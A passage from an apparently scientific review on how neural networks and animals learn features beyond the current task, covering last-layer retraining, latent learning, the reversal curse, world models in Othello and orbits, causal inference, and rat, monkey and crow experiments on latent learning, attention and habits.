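Some follow-up studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data had the same imbalance as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by separately varying the balance of the data used to train the whole network and the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the last layer's data were better balanced than the original data. In those cases, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on equally balanced data.

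The second finding supports Kirichenko and colleagues, since it suggests that unbalanced training had still produced good features. The first finding limits how a learner can use those features. The learner needs some examples in which the spurious relation fails, or at least a way to give such examples more weight. Retraining is therefore a form of adaptation rather than OOD generalisation.

Results on medical images were less clear. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. For testing and retraining, the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images.

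| Lesion | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network found many more of the cancers but raised more false alarms. Before retraining, a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the network may have missed them mainly because they made up only 12% of its training images, rather than because it relied on patches. After retraining, it was more accurate on both kinds of lesion when a patch was present, perhaps because it could tell real patches from pasted ones.

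Le and colleagues also found individual features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight of such a feature can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

According to *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), features from earlier layers are often far more useful after a change than the last layer's inputs. Classifiers trained on these earlier features without any data from the new distribution often performed about as well as last-layer retraining that used such data. The paper suggests that this may be due to neural collapse, in which the last layer's inputs become the same for all examples in a class and no longer carry information about how those examples differ. However, Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of neural collapse within the usual length of training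 on the four datasets in the first table.

### Learning more than the task requires

Training a network on labels does not reward it for learning a second feature if the first already predicts the label. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared such networks with two kinds that learn without labels: autoencoders, like those in the robot-finger experiment, and self-supervised networks. The self-supervised networks in this study learn to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image.

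Each training image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a plane. The test images paired digits and vehicles at random, and the network had to identify the vehicle. The table gives its accuracy with a last layer fitted to the original pairs, then with one fitted to random pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| How the features were learned | Last layer from original pairs | Last layer from random pairs |
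|---|---|---|
| From labels | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoders (average of four) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 51.3% | 86.1% |

The richer features helped only after the researchers refitted the last layer. Refitting did not help the network trained on labels, because that network had hardly learned to distinguish the vehicles.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test with cars and trucks, and also had trouble recovering the vehicle when the pairing was perfect. But when 1% or 5% of the training images broke the pairing, they could recover the vehicle almost as well as from a network trained on the vehicles alone. A few exceptions in training can therefore lead even a label-trained network to learn the second feature. Shi and colleagues report that learning without labels also did better than learning with labels on medical and satellite images when the training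 data had strong spurious correlations added.

Training a network repeatedly is another way to collect more features. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and joined the resulting features. The separate networks performed about equally well, and joining their features helped little on the original task. On new tasks or distributions, the joined features did substantially better than a single network of the same total size.

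In the rat's box, for example, one run might pick up the tone and another the radio. A learner with both features could switch to the tone when the radio became unreliable. If each run had a one-in-five chance of picking up the tone, at least one of five runs would pick it up 67% of the time. But no number of runs would add the lamp if the original task didn't reward learning about it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not reuse

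Even a learner that predicts everything may be unable to use what it has learned for a new purpose. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in artificial systems. Latent learning means learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one, as rats do when they learn where food is in a maze before they are hungry.

The reversal curse is a familiar failure in language models. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may be able to answer whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. It can answer both if the sentence is in its context, the text it receives along with the question. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on four sets of tasks that test for this kind of gap.

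- **Codebooks.** Each of 4,096 codebooks translates 40 input symbols into output symbols. The network saw every codebook's full definition and practised encoding messages. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a practice message. The test was to encode messages made only of those symbols, without the definition in context.
- **Reversals.** The network learned 20,000 relations between invented entities, and 19,800 of them in reverse as well. The test asked for the other 200 reversals.
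- **Connected facts.** The network read 11,000 short documents about a hierarchy of categories and their properties. The test required it to reverse facts or combine them, choosing from 64 possible answers.
- **Mazes.** Each maze contained 20 objects. The agent practised reaching 15 of them and often passed the other five. The test was to go to one of those five.

The networks scored close to zero on the crucial test for both codebooks and reversals. Yet they could reproduce the codebook definitions, including those for unpractised symbols, and could encode those symbols when the definition was in context. They had also learned to reverse relations in context.

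Training required the networks to predict or reconstruct all of their input, so a narrow objective doesn't explain the failure. They had stored the information in a form tied to how they used it during training. A rat with the same problem would predict that pulling the chain lights the lamp, but wouldn't pull the chain when lighting the lamp began to earn it food.

### Bringing past experience back

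Lampinen and colleagues then placed earlier training episodes in the network's context during both training and testing. In most tasks, at least one of these episodes was relevant and some were not. With this help, networks did very well on the codebook and reversal tests. Agents in the mazes reached the unpractised objects more often than before, but far less often than the practised ones. Performance on the connected facts improved only slightly.

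The method helped only if the network had first learned to use its context, from training examples in which one part of a document helped to predict another. Without such examples, retrieval scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. Retrieving irrelevant episodes gave no substantial benefit. For agents that learned the mazes by reward, retrieval worked well with 3,072 mazes but not with 100. For agents that learned by imitation, the retrieved episodes had to start near the agent's current position.

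The experiments also leave out the hardest part, which is finding the relevant episodes among everything the agent has stored. The researchers chose those episodes themselves. An agent could instead prepare during training, for example by practising every fact in reverse, but it would then have to guess which tasks will come up. Storing whole episodes lets the agent postpone the choice between narrow and broad features, but it has to search those episodes later.

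Other results show more flexible learning. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on separate documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, the models could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations between the words may have been enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

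Their own data support part of this reply. When similar entities had similar properties, networks did fairly well on the connected facts without retrieval, because a network can guess that eagles have wings if it has learned that other birds do. The advantage of retrieval was clearer when the researchers weakened these clues. The failure therefore seems to concern specific facts that a network can't guess from similar ones, such as who taught whom. The near-zero scores come from fairly small networks trained on artificial data, so they don't measure how often a large language model would fail.

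### Information that is present but unused

Researchers often use a probe to look for knowledge inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, for example, a new last layer could identify the vehicle from the features even though the original layer had not used that information.

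Intervening on the network is a stronger test. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They read the board position from the network's internal activity, then changed that activity to represent a different one. The predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board.

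In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network also uses the board when it learns something new. They create many small tasks in which each board position has a randomly chosen answer, 0 or 1. They train the network briefly on one task, then test it on other games. If the network uses the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for lists that lead to different positions.

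Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network trained on Othello. About 90% of the moves that the networks rated most likely were legal. Four of the five types treated identical positions more consistently than untrained networks did, but all five were worse than untrained networks at telling different positions apart. They tended not to distinguish positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers then trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the boards they produced still had the right set of legal moves.

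In this report's terms, the networks had learned a state abstraction that suits predicting the next move but is a poor basis for a different task, such as judging which player has more pieces. Across the five types, those that scored better on the invented tasks also did better on new tasks of this kind. This result is compatible with Li's, because a network can use information about the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task.

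### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly.

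In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that summarised the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the five didn't include distance. When they ran the search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

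This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because only the comparison model received the planets' masses directly. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit, so its positions give very little information about its mass. But the missing masses can't fully explain the network's errors, because a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit and the network still predicted poorly how the force varies along that orbit.

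The result shows that a network can accurately predict one kind of sequence without learning a reusable law. The theorem on general agents applies only to agents that can do far more than this. The result also doesn't rule out networks learning the law. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

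A network can also succeed on new cases without having learned reusable features. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, trained networks to move or rotate coloured shapes, then tested them on unfamiliar combinations of shape, colour and action. Three standard designs failed every test on the least familiar combination of movements. A network built to copy whole rows and columns of pixels got 100% right, but none of the networks generalised in this way to rotations. An examination of the successful network's internal features showed that, even for movements, it had not learned separate, reusable representations of shape, colour and action.

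### Teaching networks the direction of causes

Evidence about causal reasoning in language models conflicts, and much of it is old. Xun (2026) reviews the main studies in *Evidence-Type Competition*. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for GPT models on questions about everyday causation. Zhijing Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that models did poorly on formal causal questions, and in 2024 that they did little better than chance at inferring causes from statements about correlations. Because these studies tested the models of those years, they don't show whether language models of 2026 understand causation.

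Experiments that control the training data can show what networks are able to learn. In 2024 Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues trained networks on simple demonstrations of causal rules, and the networks then applied the rules to more complex causal graphs. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and others showed that agents trained only on recorded data could learn how to run useful experiments, provided that they could then intervene.

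In a July 2026 study, Xun examined cases where the correlation between two variables has the opposite sign from the effect of intervening. For example, sicker patients may take more of a drug and also recover less often, so the drug seems harmful even though it helps. Xun generated artificial worlds where a hidden cause makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raises Y. The network receives four or more records from a world and must predict Y after an intervention on X.

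When the records in its context were purely observational, the network predicted larger effects as the share of interventional examples in training rose, but it did not get the sign right more often. The type of record in the context mattered much more. The table shows results for 50 worlds, with a separate network trained for each type of context.

| Records in context | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
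|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The second network could use interventions but often didn't. Doubling the interventional records did not help, but with the observations removed, it got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. A larger version, with 0.93 billion parameters, still got the direction wrong more often with mixed records (14 of 44 worlds) than with interventions alone (3 of 50). With interventions alone, however, it got the direction right in only 14 worlds and predicted almost no effect in the other 33.

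The score of 41 out of 50 is less impressive than it looks. Raising X raised Y in every training and test world, so a network that always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun found a tendency to predict increases by testing the networks on textbook problems with effects in both directions. The network trained on interventions alone predicted a positive effect in 24 of 27 problems where the true effect was negative.

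Xun then retrained the networks on worlds with both positive and negative effects. The network that saw only interventions learned to tell the two apart in worlds like those it had trained on, where it predicted about three-quarters of the true effect on average. The network that also saw observations barely responded to the interventions. On the textbook problems, both networks still tended to predict that raising X would raise Y.

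## Experiments with animals

Rats can learn things about their surroundings that are of no use at the time, and use them later when the goal changes. They also learn to ignore cues that don't matter, which makes them slower to use those cues if they start to matter. Psychologists have studied both abilities for about a century, and nearly all of their results concern what an animal can predict. Only a few experiments test whether an animal knows what causes what, and researchers disagree about how to explain the results.

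### Exploring a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theory was that learning strengthens links between situations and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a popular analogy of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. If only reward strengthens the links, a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn nothing that helps it find food there later.

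In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run through a maze of six T-shaped junctions, each with a blind alley. Some rats found food at the end, while others found an empty food box. According to *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of such studies, the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. When Blodgett then put food in the box, these rats almost immediately made as few errors as those that had found food all along.

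In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a similar experiment with three groups of rats, giving each rat one trial per day. The table summarises the learning curves as described in *Tell me why* and in *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure from Macmillan.

| Group | First ten days | From day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Food every day | Steady improvement | Good performance |
| Never any food | Little improvement | Little improvement |
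| Food from day 11 | Little improvement | As good as the group with daily food, or faster |

One meal closed a gap that had opened over ten days. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reward influences whether an animal shows what it has learned, rather than whether it learns. He called this latent learning.

The learning sometimes showed before the rats received any food. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, points out that unrewarded rats can start to avoid blind alleys within 15 minutes. Any improvement before the food arrives suggests that something in the maze was already rewarding them.

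### Rewards that nobody intended

Leaving the maze may be one such reward. If the experimenter always lifts the rat out of the food box, the rat may come to prefer that box even when it is empty. Escaping from a blind alley may also be a reward.

Jensen reports that Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale used slight early preferences of this kind to explain the sudden improvement without assuming that the rat has a map. Suppose that exploration leaves the correct turn with a habit strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn with 0.5. The rat's tendency to take each turn is its habit strength multiplied by the rat's drive for food. If the multiplier is 1, the tendencies differ by only 0.1, and the rat makes many errors. If finding food raises the multiplier to 5, they differ by 0.5, and errors fall sharply although the rat has learned nothing new about the route.

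Jensen tested a related explanation, that exploring rats tire of the cues in blind alleys and learn to avoid them. In his first study, about 11 of 21 rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while the rest stayed in a smaller maze. The explorers did better once food appeared. In a second study, the rats explored only the correct path, with the blind alleys closed off, and had no advantage when the alleys opened. In a third, the maze was a network of hexagons with no blind alleys, and exploring it did not help either.

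These results count against the view that rats always build a useful map. But the groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, and Jensen himself calls the design of the second study unclear.

Other experiments are harder to explain by an aversion to blind alleys. In 1949 John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze with a different box at the end of each arm. He later put each rat directly into one of the boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most rats chose the arm that led to that box, while rats that had not explored the maze did no better than chance. Neither arm was a blind alley, and no rat had run to food in the maze before, so an existing habit could not have favoured the correct side.

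Tolman and Henry Gleitman reversed the method in the same year. Their rats found food equally often in both end boxes of a T-shaped maze. The researchers then carried the boxes to another room, fed each rat in one box and gave it an electric shock in the other. When they returned the boxes to the maze two hours later, 22 of 25 rats avoided the side with the shock box. If each rat had chosen at random, at least 22 would have avoided that side in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

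### When a strong need narrows what rats learn

Croake sorts the studies into four types. Counting the results he lists gives this tally.

| What the rats did before the test | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ran through the maze with little or no reward | 6 | 2 |
| Explored freely, usually with no food present | 9 | 2 |
| Ran past food or water when neither hungry nor thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Ran while hungry or thirsty, past a reward that did not meet that need | 6 | 11 |

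The counts are rough. Croake counts one result as positive although he says it was not statistically significant, and he explains most failures after the fact, for instance by noting that the experimenters used dry food instead of wet mash. Still, the last row differs clearly from the others. Thirsty rats that ran past food every day often failed to go back to it when they became hungry. Croake suggests that a strong need can distract a rat so much that it doesn't notice the other reward.

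An experiment from 1951 suggests that a thirsty rat may learn where food is without showing it. Edward Walker trained thirsty rats for ten days in a maze with water on one side and food on the other, until 95% of their choices were for the water. He then removed the water and kept the rats thirsty for another seven days, until they chose both sides equally often. When he made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often than chance. A test right after the first ten days might have missed this knowledge, because the habit of going to the water was so strong.

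### What a predictive map explains

None of these results requires a causal model. A successor representation stores the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ from the earlier formula for a policy's values, v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r. This matrix does not depend on the rewards r. Each entry is the number of visits the animal can expect to make to one place after starting from another, with later visits counting for less.

An animal that has this matrix can adapt to a new reward immediately. Suppose the left arm of a T-shaped maze leads to the left box in one step and γ is 0.9. Before there is any food, the rat's matrix contains 0.9 for the left box after the left arm and 0 after the right arm. When the rat finds food worth 10 in the left box, the left arm becomes worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right arm 0, so the rat can choose the left arm without first having to run to the food.

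The matrix depends on how the rat behaved while exploring, because this kind of map partly records the rat's usual paths. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this to explain an old experiment in which the kind of exploration significantly affected later learning. Some rats explored for five days in trials that ended where food would later appear, while others only got used to confinement.

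A successor representation is slow to adapt when the layout changes. If somebody blocks the passage to the left box, the stored number remains 0.9 until the rat experiences the new route. An animal that stored single steps could delete the blocked one and work out a detour. Tolman and colleagues tried to test for this flexibility in 1946. They taught 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding raised path to food, then blocked the path and offered others that fanned out from the platform. If the rats had a map of the room, they should have taken the path that pointed towards the food.

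*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from 2026, finds that the sunburst maze result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts in this maze. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have learned to approach the light. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen reviews 48 introductory textbooks and criticises them for presenting a cognitive map as the only possible explanation of latent learning. The evidence for learning without obvious reward is much better than the evidence for a flexible map of space.

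### Learning that one sound follows another

Mazes always contain possible hidden rewards, such as escape. Sensory preconditioning reduces this problem by using neutral cues. Wilfred Brogden introduced the method in 1939 in experiments with dogs. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) describes a modern version with rats and four sounds, including a siren and a clicker.

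1. In two sessions, the rat hears sound A followed by B, and sound C followed by D. There are six of each pair per session and no food.
2. In six further sessions, B comes before two sucrose pellets and D comes before nothing, six times each per session.
3. In the test, the rat hears A and C without food.

Rats typically go to the food cup more often for A than for C, even though neither sound has ever come before food. The difference must therefore depend on the 12 times each rat heard A before B, when B had no value.

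The usual explanation is that A makes the rat expect B, and B makes it expect food. *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats' gustatory sensory preconditioning* considers another, in which the rat stores the two cues as a single blended event, so that anything it learns about one also applies to the other. That study gave rats two flavours at once and found evidence that blending contributes. Playing one sound after the other should make blending less likely. Another possibility is that B reminds the rat of A during the food sessions, and A becomes linked to food then.

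*Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* reports that the rats' response to A depends on how much they currently want the food. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. The neurons showed clear signs of acquiring the pairings between sounds before any food was given. The rats had therefore stored a relation before it was useful, whichever explanation is right for the later stages.

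A broad learner can have more experience of an irrelevant relation and still use it less later. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats that heard 48 pairings of sounds A and B responded less in the test than rats usually do after 12.

Lampinen and colleagues named their tests of neural networks after findings of this kind. However, a rat in this experiment needs to know only that B tends to follow A. It would respond the same way whether A caused B or a hidden timer produced both.

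### Learning what to ignore

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that rats may learn very little about a cue if they already know another that predicts the same outcome, an effect known as blocking. He first taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then presented the noise together with a light before the same shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start feared the light much more.

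Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula that explains it:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (actual outcome − total prediction).

Suppose food is worth 10 and the rat in the invented box has learned to expect 10 when the tone sounds. If the radio now plays along with the tone, the prediction is already correct, so the bracket is 0 and the radio gains no strength. If the two sounds had started together and were equally noticeable, each would have reached a strength of 5.

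Blocking would protect this rat when the radio later became unreliable, because the rat had never learned to rely on it. But whichever cue is learned first blocks the other. A rat that had first learned to follow the radio would learn nothing about the tone, although the tone is the real cause. When the radio stopped being useful, that rat would have to learn about the tone from the beginning.

Animals also learn that a cue is useless. If a tone and food occur independently of each other for many sessions, and the tone then begins to predict food, rats are slow to learn the connection. In 1975, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that this effect, called learned irrelevance, occurs because animals pay more attention to good predictors and less to poor ones.

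John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the opposite in 1980. In their theory, attention to a cue depends on how surprising its outcome was last time:

attention on the next trial = | actual outcome − total prediction |.

If a tone always comes before food worth 10, the rat's surprise falls to 0, and so does its attention to the tone. If the tone comes before food only half the time, the rat expects 5 and is wrong by 5 every time, so its attention stays high. Pearce and Hall had supporting evidence from 1979, when they found that rats that had learned that a tone predicted a weak shock were slow to learn when it began to predict a stronger one.

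*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that, after a change, a cue that has been reliable should speed up learning of a new task according to Mackintosh, but slow it down according to Pearce and Hall. Attending to cues it can trust plausibly helps an animal that must act now, and attending to cues it doesn't yet understand plausibly helps it improve its predictions. Hybrid models combine the two rules.

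### When another dimension becomes relevant

A shift test measures how much attention to one kind of cue helps or hinders an animal's later learning. In an intradimensional shift, the objects are new, but the same dimension, such as odour, still determines the reward. In an extradimensional shift, a dimension that the animal had learned to ignore now determines the reward.

*Chemogenetics Reveal an Anterior Cingulate–Thalamic Pathway for Attending to Task-Relevant Information* tested rats that dug for food in pots filled with different materials and scented with different spices. At one stage, a rat might find food in the pot that smelled of paprika, whether the pot contained short or long wire. The rat next had to choose lemongrass over nutmeg, whether the pot held buttons or beads. Then the food was always in the left chamber, and both odour and material became irrelevant.

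Suppose a rat considers only rules of the form "choose this odour", "choose this material" or "choose this side". With two options in each dimension, there are six possible rules. A rat that attends only to odour has only two possible rules, so it can learn which odour to follow from a single dig, whether or not it finds food. A rat that attends to all three dimensions still has three possible rules after the first dig and needs at least one more dig to find the correct one. When side becomes relevant, the rat that attends only to odour cannot find the correct rule until it widens its attention.

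*Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* used a similar setup, with 18 rats choosing between maze arms marked by coloured lights and odours. The rats had to choose correctly at least 75% of the time in a day before a shift. The study explains their learning by how much attention they gave to each dimension.

How much a narrow focus slows later learning can depend on which feature the learner must switch to. In *Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations*, Baxter and Gaffan (2006) gave one group of monkeys six problems in which only shape mattered and another group six in which only colour mattered. Both groups learned at the same rate. In the next three problems, the other dimension mattered. Monkeys that switched from colour to shape learned more slowly, but those that switched from shape to colour did not.

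The monkeys could therefore still use colour after practising with shape. An animal may keep noticing a prominent feature even when it has long been useless, which would make it easier to start using the feature if it became relevant. These tests also offer only a few dimensions, all visible to the animal on every trial, so they measure how long it takes to redirect attention, not how long it would take to discover a variable it had never represented.

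### What an animal's own actions change

An animal may also have to learn whether it controls something that it wants. Psychologists test this by giving free rewards, a procedure known as contingency degradation. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the researchers divided each 20-minute session into one-second periods. The first press in any period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. In the critical sessions, periods without a press had the same 1-in-20 chance. The rat's control over food is the difference between the two:

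P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

A rat would receive 60 pellets on average whether it pressed the lever in all 1,200 periods or in none of them, so the lever gives it no empowerment, in the sense defined earlier, over the food.

Animals normally respond less when they also get free food, but this could be just because they are full or busy eating. To check, experimenters compare sessions in which the free food is the same kind that responding earns with sessions in which it is a different kind. *Controlling one's world* did this with primates and two kinds of juice. If the animals respond less only when the free juice is the kind they can earn, fullness can't be the reason.

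This knowledge is causal in a limited sense. The animal compares what happens when it acts with what happens when it doesn't, so its choices serve as interventions, provided that nothing else influences both those choices and the food. It needs to know only one causal relation, the effect of its action on the food, which is the kind a learner at the narrow end of the range would represent.

### When a practised action outlives its goal

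Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal uses its knowledge of what an action produces when its goal changes. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a poison that makes the rat ill. In the test, the rat can press the lever again but gets no food, so it can't learn by trial and error that pressing now produces food it doesn't want. If it presses less than before, it must know which food the lever produces and that it no longer wants that food.

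Christopher Adams discovered in the early 1980s that the amount of training can affect the result. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which summarises his work and a series of replications, rats with moderate training pressed less after devaluation, but overtrained rats kept pressing. The overtrained rats' habit connects the situation directly to the action without representing the outcome, so it is about as narrow as a representation can be. It is quick and needs no planning, but it doesn't respond to a task shift.

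When a habit forms depends on more than the amount of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial. Thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session, but this sensitivity disappeared within six sessions. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 sessions of pressing for alcohol still pressed less after drinking alcohol just before the test. Sensitivity rose in some of these rats and fell in others after session 50, but the average did not change significantly.

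*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that many studies find no habit even after extensive training. One such study trained rats to perform two actions, each for its own food. These rats have a reason to keep track of which action produces which food, unlike rats with only one lever and one food. A cue that always starts the trial also makes it easier to respond without thinking about the outcome.

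The effect has been even less reliable in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failures to induce habits experimentally. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) adds that some apparent habits result from poor devaluation, because a participant who still wants the reward will keep working for it. Overtraining can make an animal insensitive to a changed goal, but it does not do so reliably.

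### Tones that a rat produces itself

In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish between observing an event and causing it. The rats learned in separate trials that a light came before a tone and that the same light came before sucrose. The experimenters then put a lever in the box. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while the others heard the same pattern of tones no matter what they did.

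The logic is the same as in the clinic with the fever drug. If the light causes both the tone and the food, a tone the rat merely hears is evidence that the light has occurred, so food should follow, but a tone the rat has produced by pressing the lever is no evidence of a light. If the tone causes the light and the light causes food, food should follow whether or not the rat produced the tone.

| Causal graph | Rat hears the tone | Rat produces the tone |
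|---|---|---|
| Light causes tone; light causes food | Look for food | Don't look for food |
| Tone causes light; light causes food | Look for food | Look for food |

Among rats trained with the light as a common cause, those that produced the tone themselves looked for food less often than those that only heard it. Blaisdell and colleagues found no such difference among rats trained with the tone at the start of a chain. This contrast is the strongest evidence for a causal model in the animal literature.

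A predictive map does not easily explain this result. The tone never came before food in the common-cause training, so a rat that only predicted forwards would not expect food after the tone, whether or not it had produced the tone itself. To look for food, the rat has to go back from the tone to the light and then forward to the food. A chain of associations could also do that, but it would lead to the same expectation in both cases.

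According to *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018), Blaisdell and colleagues' interpretation assumes that rats treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one, and that they combine relations learned in separate trials into one model. The experiment can support these assumptions only if no simpler mechanism produces the same behaviour.

Dominic Dwyer and colleagues argued in their 2009 reappraisal that the result might have a simpler explanation. A rat that has just pressed the lever is still at the lever, and pressing competes with checking for food. A rat that hears tones at arbitrary moments is more often free to go to the food. Rats could therefore check less often after their own tones without making any inference about the light. Competition between responses doesn't easily explain why the chain version would give a different result, so the case for causal inference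 depends heavily on how reliable that difference is.

Even if the original interpretation is right, the rats may have needed much less than a full causal model. They might have needed to know only that a tone produced by the lever is not evidence about the light. Such knowledge would help any animal that often makes noise, because it could ignore the sounds of its own movements when it listens for food or danger.

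### Crows that learn from use but not from watching

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so they are natural candidates for tests of causal reasoning. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (2011), Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues gave them a tube of water with food floating out of reach. The crows did not use stones spontaneously, but quickly learned to drop them in to raise the water. They also learned to choose objects that worked, and some discarded useless objects before seeing their effect on the water.

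The crows did not learn to tell objects apart when the link between an object and the reward was arbitrary. Their learning seems to have favoured relations that make physical sense, and Taylor and colleagues infer that the birds weren't simply counting how often each object led to food. Such a bias helps after a change that doesn't alter the physics, because the crow has fewer possibilities to test, but it makes learning harder when an experimenter's apparatus follows arbitrary rules.

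Crows may use tools skilfully without understanding how they work. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* examined crows that drop stones onto a platform, which collapses and releases food, and found that they chose objects without regard to weight. A crow could drop a stone without knowing that contact makes the platform collapse. It might have learned that contact with the platform leads to food, or it might have tried to use the stone to reach further and let go when that failed.

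In 2014 Taylor and others tested for causal knowledge more directly. They looked at whether crows that had seen one event lead to a reward would invent an action to cause that event, and the crows did not. The equivalent for a rat in the box would be to see the lamp light up by itself just before food arrives, and then look for a way to light it. An animal could predict food accurately from the lamp without ever trying to light it.

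The failure is evidence that crows do not turn predictions into interventions as a causal model would allow. They may still learn something about causes, since the same species learns quickly from the effects of its own actions. A crow might also fail because it did not think of the necessary movement or had stopped attending to the object.

### Does dopamine signal causes?

Researchers also look for the learning rule in the brain. Neurons that release dopamine fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) traces the usual explanation back to theories of conditioning. In its standard form, dopamine signals the prediction error

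δ = r + γ · v(s′) − v(s),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. This is a forward-looking rule, since it adjusts predictions about what comes next.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2022. In their account, called ANCCR, an animal that receives something meaningful looks back for its cause. The basic quantity is how much more often a cue comes before rewards than one would expect from how common the cue is:

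P(cue before | reward) − P(cue).

Suppose that in 1,000 short periods a tone sounds 100 times and food arrives 50 times, always after a tone. An animal that looks forward from the tone would find that it raises the chance of food from 0.05 to 0.5. An animal that looks back from the food would find that the chance a tone came first is 1, compared with 0.1 in general. The two measures contain related information, but the animal that looks back has to update its memory only 50 times, once for each piece of food. It doesn't have to search for the causes of most events around it.

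*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that ANCCR also makes memories of earlier events fade more slowly when rewards are further apart, so an animal that eats rarely can connect food with a more distant cause.

Qian and colleagues designed a study to decide between the two accounts. They trained animals on a cue that predicted reward, then added extra rewards, some with their own cue and some without one. The extra rewards without a cue weakened the original association more than those with one.

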